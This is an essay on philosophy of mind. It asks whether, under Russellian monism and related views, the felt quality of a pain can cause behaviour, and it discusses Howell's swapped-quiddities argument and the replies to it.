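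Russellian monists do add to the laws of nature. Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, count the laws linking particular quiddities to particular dispositions as laws of nature, although these laws change no prediction. Emergent versions of the view add a further law that produces the woman's pain once her particles reach a certain arrangement. The pain then no longer consists of the quiddities that help to move the ions, so it either has no effect on her hand or has powers of its own. If it has its own powers, the ions' dispositions are not enough to explain the movement.

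### Howell's swapped quiddities

Howell argues that the feel of the pain is idle even if the pain consists of quiddities. He lets R stand for the quality of seeing red and G for the quality of seeing green, and asks us to compare three possible worlds:

| World | What underlies negative charge? | What does R underlie? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | Negative charge |
| 2 | G | Negative spin |
| 3 | Either R or G | Negative charge, as G also does |

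R feels the same in worlds 1 and 2 but has different effects. In world 3, R and G feel different but have the same effects. Howell concludes that whatever accounts for a quiddity's effects must differ from whatever accounts for its feel, and that only the former is needed to explain what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose quiddity Q1 underlies negative charge, but Q2 could have done so instead. Negative charge would have the same effects either way, so Q1 seems, in Howell's phrase, "just along for the causal ride".

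Now imagine a swap throughout the woman's brain, so that the same pattern of charges makes up a pleasant warmth. The ions move as before, and she still puts down the pan and says "That hurt", although it didn't. If her words would have been the same whatever she felt, it is hard to see how they could be evidence of what she feels. Philosophers call this the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and it is usually a problem for epiphenomenalists. In *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, Lok-Chi Chan (2020) argues against the defences of Russellian monism that Chalmers and Seager have offered on this point.

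Howell considers the objection that his reasoning proves too much. When he was writing, Barack Obama was president of the United States, but Mitt Romney could have been president instead. This does not show that Obama lacked the powers of a president. Howell agrees, but says that Obama had those powers because he was president, not because he was Obama. Likewise, a quiddity may have effects without having them because of its feel.

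A Russellian monist could say instead that nothing about R explains why it underlies charge in one world and spin in another, because the laws simply differ. Howell replies that this undermines the reason for believing in quiddities, which was that something about a thing must account for its dispositions. If R can have its role without anything about R explaining it, an electron could equally have its charge without anything about the electron explaining it. This objection is harder to answer than the swap itself, because it concerns the argument for quiddities, on which the view rests.

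Morris (2016) argues similarly in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* that if a world could have our physical structure without quiddities, God could have created everything physics describes without them, and would have needed them only to create experience.

### Must a cause guarantee its effect?

Alter and Coleman reply that Howell's argument depends on an ambiguity in "could have". Striking a match causes it to light, even though it would not do so under very different laws of nature. Similarly, Q1 can contribute to the effects of negative charge even if Q2 would have done so under other laws.

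On their account, a swap shows that something is idle only if the swap could happen under the actual laws. Under those laws, a yellow brick would also break the window, so the red brick's colour plays no part in breaking it. But if it is a law that only Q1 underlies negative charge, then Q2 could not replace Q1 without a change in the laws, so the swap does not show that Q1 is idle.

Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, thinks this reply misses Howell's point. Howell's worlds are physically indistinguishable, because exchanging the quiddities along with the laws that link them to charge changes no physical event. The match case differs because laws that stop a struck match from lighting do change what physically happens.

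Hashemi's objection doesn't show that quiddities are not causes, since a nail holds up a picture even if a screw would have done just as well. But the nail holds the picture up because it is rigid, and the screw would have been rigid too. The question is whether the painfulness of the woman's pain is more like the nail's rigidity, which explains the effect, or more like its being a nail rather than a screw, which doesn't. Alter and Coleman have a good case that her pain can be among the causes, but they have not shown that its feel explains why she let go. They also admit that if the laws about quiddities could have been different, those laws may seem as arbitrary as the ones dualists use to connect mind and body.

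### Could the link be necessary?

Others deny that swaps are possible at all. The encyclopedia lists Chalmers and Hedda Hassel Mørch among those who say that a Russellian monist can take the link between quiddities and dispositions to be necessary. If R necessarily gives its bearer negative charge, world 2 is impossible, but world 3 remains possible because G might also give its bearer negative charge. Alter and Coleman point out that to rule out every swap, the necessity must run in both directions, so that negative charge also requires R.

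Howell accepts that a necessary link would probably defeat his argument, but thinks that positing one undermines the zombie argument, which is what usually persuades people to become Russellian monists. Russellian monists can also conceive of pain without any physical structure, as Descartes did. If they dismiss this possibility as an illusion, physicalists can dismiss zombies in the same way.

The problem is worse if the necessity runs in both directions, because any world with our physical structure would also have our quiddities and our experiences. Even a structural zombie, which copies only the woman's physical structure, would be impossible. Alter and Coleman answer that we know too little about quiddities to trust what we seem to conceive, and that with more knowledge a zombie might seem as absurd as a round square. They concede that the more their case relies on hope, the weaker it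 is. Russellian monists can still say that physical structure does not ground experience, since one thing can guarantee another without grounding it. For example, a shadow guarantees that there is a light, but the light does not exist because of the shadow. However, Russellian monists can no longer use the possibility of structural zombies to argue that structure does not ground experience.

Our own actions give a different reason to believe in a necessary link. David Hume denied that we ever experience one thing making another happen. James argued in 1911 that we do experience this when we act, and that if all causation is like this, panpsychism is true. Pain is a promising example, since it is hard to see how someone could feel the pain of a burn and not wish to be rid of it. If the feel itself produces the wish, a pleasant warmth could not have produced it instead.

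The neurological condition pain asymbolia seems to count against a necessary link between pain and avoidance. People with the condition report feeling pain but do not mind it or try to avoid it. One could reply that they feel only part of what others feel, and that the unpleasant part is missing. This is plausible, but it makes unpleasantness, rather than pain, the thing necessarily linked to avoidance. That link is harder to test, because the main sign that the unpleasantness is missing is that the person does not mind the pain. Even if the link holds for human pain, much more argument would be needed to show that something about an electron's quiddity makes it repel other electrons.

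### Does the pain inherit the powers of its parts?

Even if Q1 helps each ion to move because of its own nature, the woman asked about her pain, not about anything in a sodium ion. William Robinson objects that consciousness does not inherit the powers of the quiddities that make it up. The encyclopedia reports the reply that this is a general worry about large things and their small parts, not one about consciousness in particular. It would apply equally to a billiard ball, which moves another ball even though its particles are enough to move the second ball.

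Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, applies panpsychists' argument against dualism to panpsychism. Panpsychists argue that if neurons are enough to move the hand, a separate pain plays no part in moving it. But on their own view, the tiny experiences beneath physical dispositions are enough to move the hand, so by the same reasoning the woman's pain plays no part either. Panpsychists can avoid this conclusion if the tiny experiences make up her pain as particles make up a ball. Whether tiny experiences could combine in this way is the combination problem.

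Baysan concludes that panpsychists have an advantage in explaining mental causation only if they solve the combination problem, so the two cannot be counted separately for and against their view. If they say that tiny experiences make up the pain and that nothing explains how, a dualist can say that the pain gets its powers from the neurons through an equally unexplained law. Alter and Coleman do not try to explain how powers pass from small things to large ones, and they accept that the combination problem may have no adequate solution. Panprotopsychists likewise have the advantage only if they can show how pain could consist of things that are not experiences.

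Despite this criticism, panpsychism could still have an advantage over dualism. If a pain consisted of tiny experiences, it would not be an additional cause, whereas on dualism it always is. Baysan's argument shows that panpsychists do not yet have this advantage.

### Neutral events as causes

In Russell's 1927 theory, the woman's pain is one of the events in her brain, so it can help move her hand, as other brain events do, without violating causal closure.

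Whether being mental makes any difference is less clear. For Russell, the pain counts as mental partly because of how it is connected to the woman's memories and to her letting go. It would be circular to say that it has these connections because it is mental, just as it would be circular to say that a man has nieces because he is an uncle. James also sorted experiences by their effects, so an experience that moves a hand counts as physical in that series of events.

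This is not much of a loss, because the woman cares whether the quality of her pain matters, not how philosophers classify it. Russell faces Howell's question because he held that physics captures only the structure of events. An event with a different quality but the same place in that structure would fit the same equations. Panqualityists such as Coleman face the question too. They explain awareness by the arrangement of the brain, which certainly has effects, but the painful quality itself is a quiddity and might be swapped for another.

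Mach can avoid the question because he wanted to replace the idea of a cause with that of a function, a rule for how some elements vary with others. Asking whether the pain matters then means asking whether the woman's movements vary with it. They do, and in Mach's view there is no further fact about what makes them happen. This makes sense of what she says, but only weakly, and it won't satisfy someone who thinks, as Nagel does, that a true cause makes its effect happen.

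### Two sides that do not act on each other

Spinoza denies that the pain moves the hand, because he thinks that it leads only to other ideas, such as the thought of letting go. But he also holds that the pain and a certain state of her body are the same thing. If that state moves her hand, then the pain apparently moves it too, just as anyone who met Samuel Clemens met Mark Twain. To avoid this conclusion, Spinoza has to say that one thing explains another only when we conceive of both under the same attribute. Howell describes a similar dispute about the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that mental events have physical effects because they are also physical events. Jaegwon Kim and other critics asked whether mental events have these effects because of their mental properties, and Spinoza would say that they don't.

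Spinoza does, however, offer an explanation of why pain goes with avoidance. In the *Ethics*, he argues that each thing strives to continue in existence, and that pain is a kind of passage to having less power to act. A person therefore strives to get rid of whatever causes her pain, and under the attribute of extension the same striving is her body's resistance to damage. This explains more than a bare correlation would, but it relies on his account of pain, and one can still ask why losing power should hurt.

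Atmanspacher argues that causal laws cannot explain correlations between mind and matter because a cause comes before its effect, whereas a mental state and the corresponding physical state occur together. This may be true of the woman's pain and the firing of her neurons. But she lets go a second after the pain, so the argument gives no reason to deny that the pain causes the movement. To deny that, he would have to add that mental states never affect later physical ones, which is the point in dispute.

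He also claims that dual-aspect monism explains and even predicts the correlations. But a common source would explain the correlations equally well if burns felt pleasantly warm and people still let go of hot pans, so he restates the fact that pain goes with avoidance without explaining it.

Nagel does better in principle, because his central state necessarily both tends to produce avoidance and feels like pain from the inside. Hashemi similarly argues that panpsychists can answer Howell if they adopt dual-aspect monism. If the experience and the disposition are two sides of one essence and cannot occur apart, nobody could swap one and keep the other. Asking which side moves the hand would be like asking whether the duck or the rabbit uses up the ink in a duck-rabbit drawing. But neither Nagel nor Hashemi can identify anything in a pain and a disposition that shows why they must go together.

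### Comparing the answers

| View | Does the pain help to move the hand? | Does its feel matter? | Is causal closure safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive panpsychism and panprotopsychism | Yes, if small ingredients can make up a pain | Only if the link between quiddity and disposition is necessary, or if a weaker link is enough | Yes |
| Emergent panpsychism | Only if the pain has powers of its own | It could | Not if the pain has such powers |
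| Russell's neutral monism | Yes, as an event in the brain | Unclear, for Howell's reason | Yes |
| Mach's neutral monism | Yes, in the sense that the movement varies with it | There is no further question | Yes |
| Spinoza | No, but it leads to the thought of letting go | Yes, within thought | Yes |
| Atmanspacher | No | Not to the movement | Yes |
| Nagel's general monism | Yes | Yes, if the necessary link exists | Yes, if what underlies mind and matter leaves physical predictions unchanged |

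No experiment could distinguish a world in which Q1 underlies charge from one in which Q2 does, because people in both would behave and speak identically. Experiments could still provide evidence about closure. If physicists found that ions in the brain move in ways that physical forces do not explain, emergent panpsychism and interactionist dualism would gain support, and keeping closure would no longer be an advantage of the other views in the table.

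Otherwise the choice depends partly on what causation is. If Mach is right, the woman's movements only have to vary with her pain, and Howell's question does not arise. If a cause has to produce its effect through its own nature, we need an explanation of how the feel of a pain could do this. The best evidence would be a derivation that starts from what the pain is like and shows, without relying on observations of how people behave, that anyone who had it would try to end it. Such a derivation would rule out the swap for pain, but not for charge, because nobody knows the quiddity of charge.

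Russellian monists who want to say that the woman let go because of how the pain felt therefore have good reason to believe in a necessary link between feeling and disposition. But the more firmly they believe in this link, the less they can rely on the conceivability of zombies, which led many people to reject physicalism.
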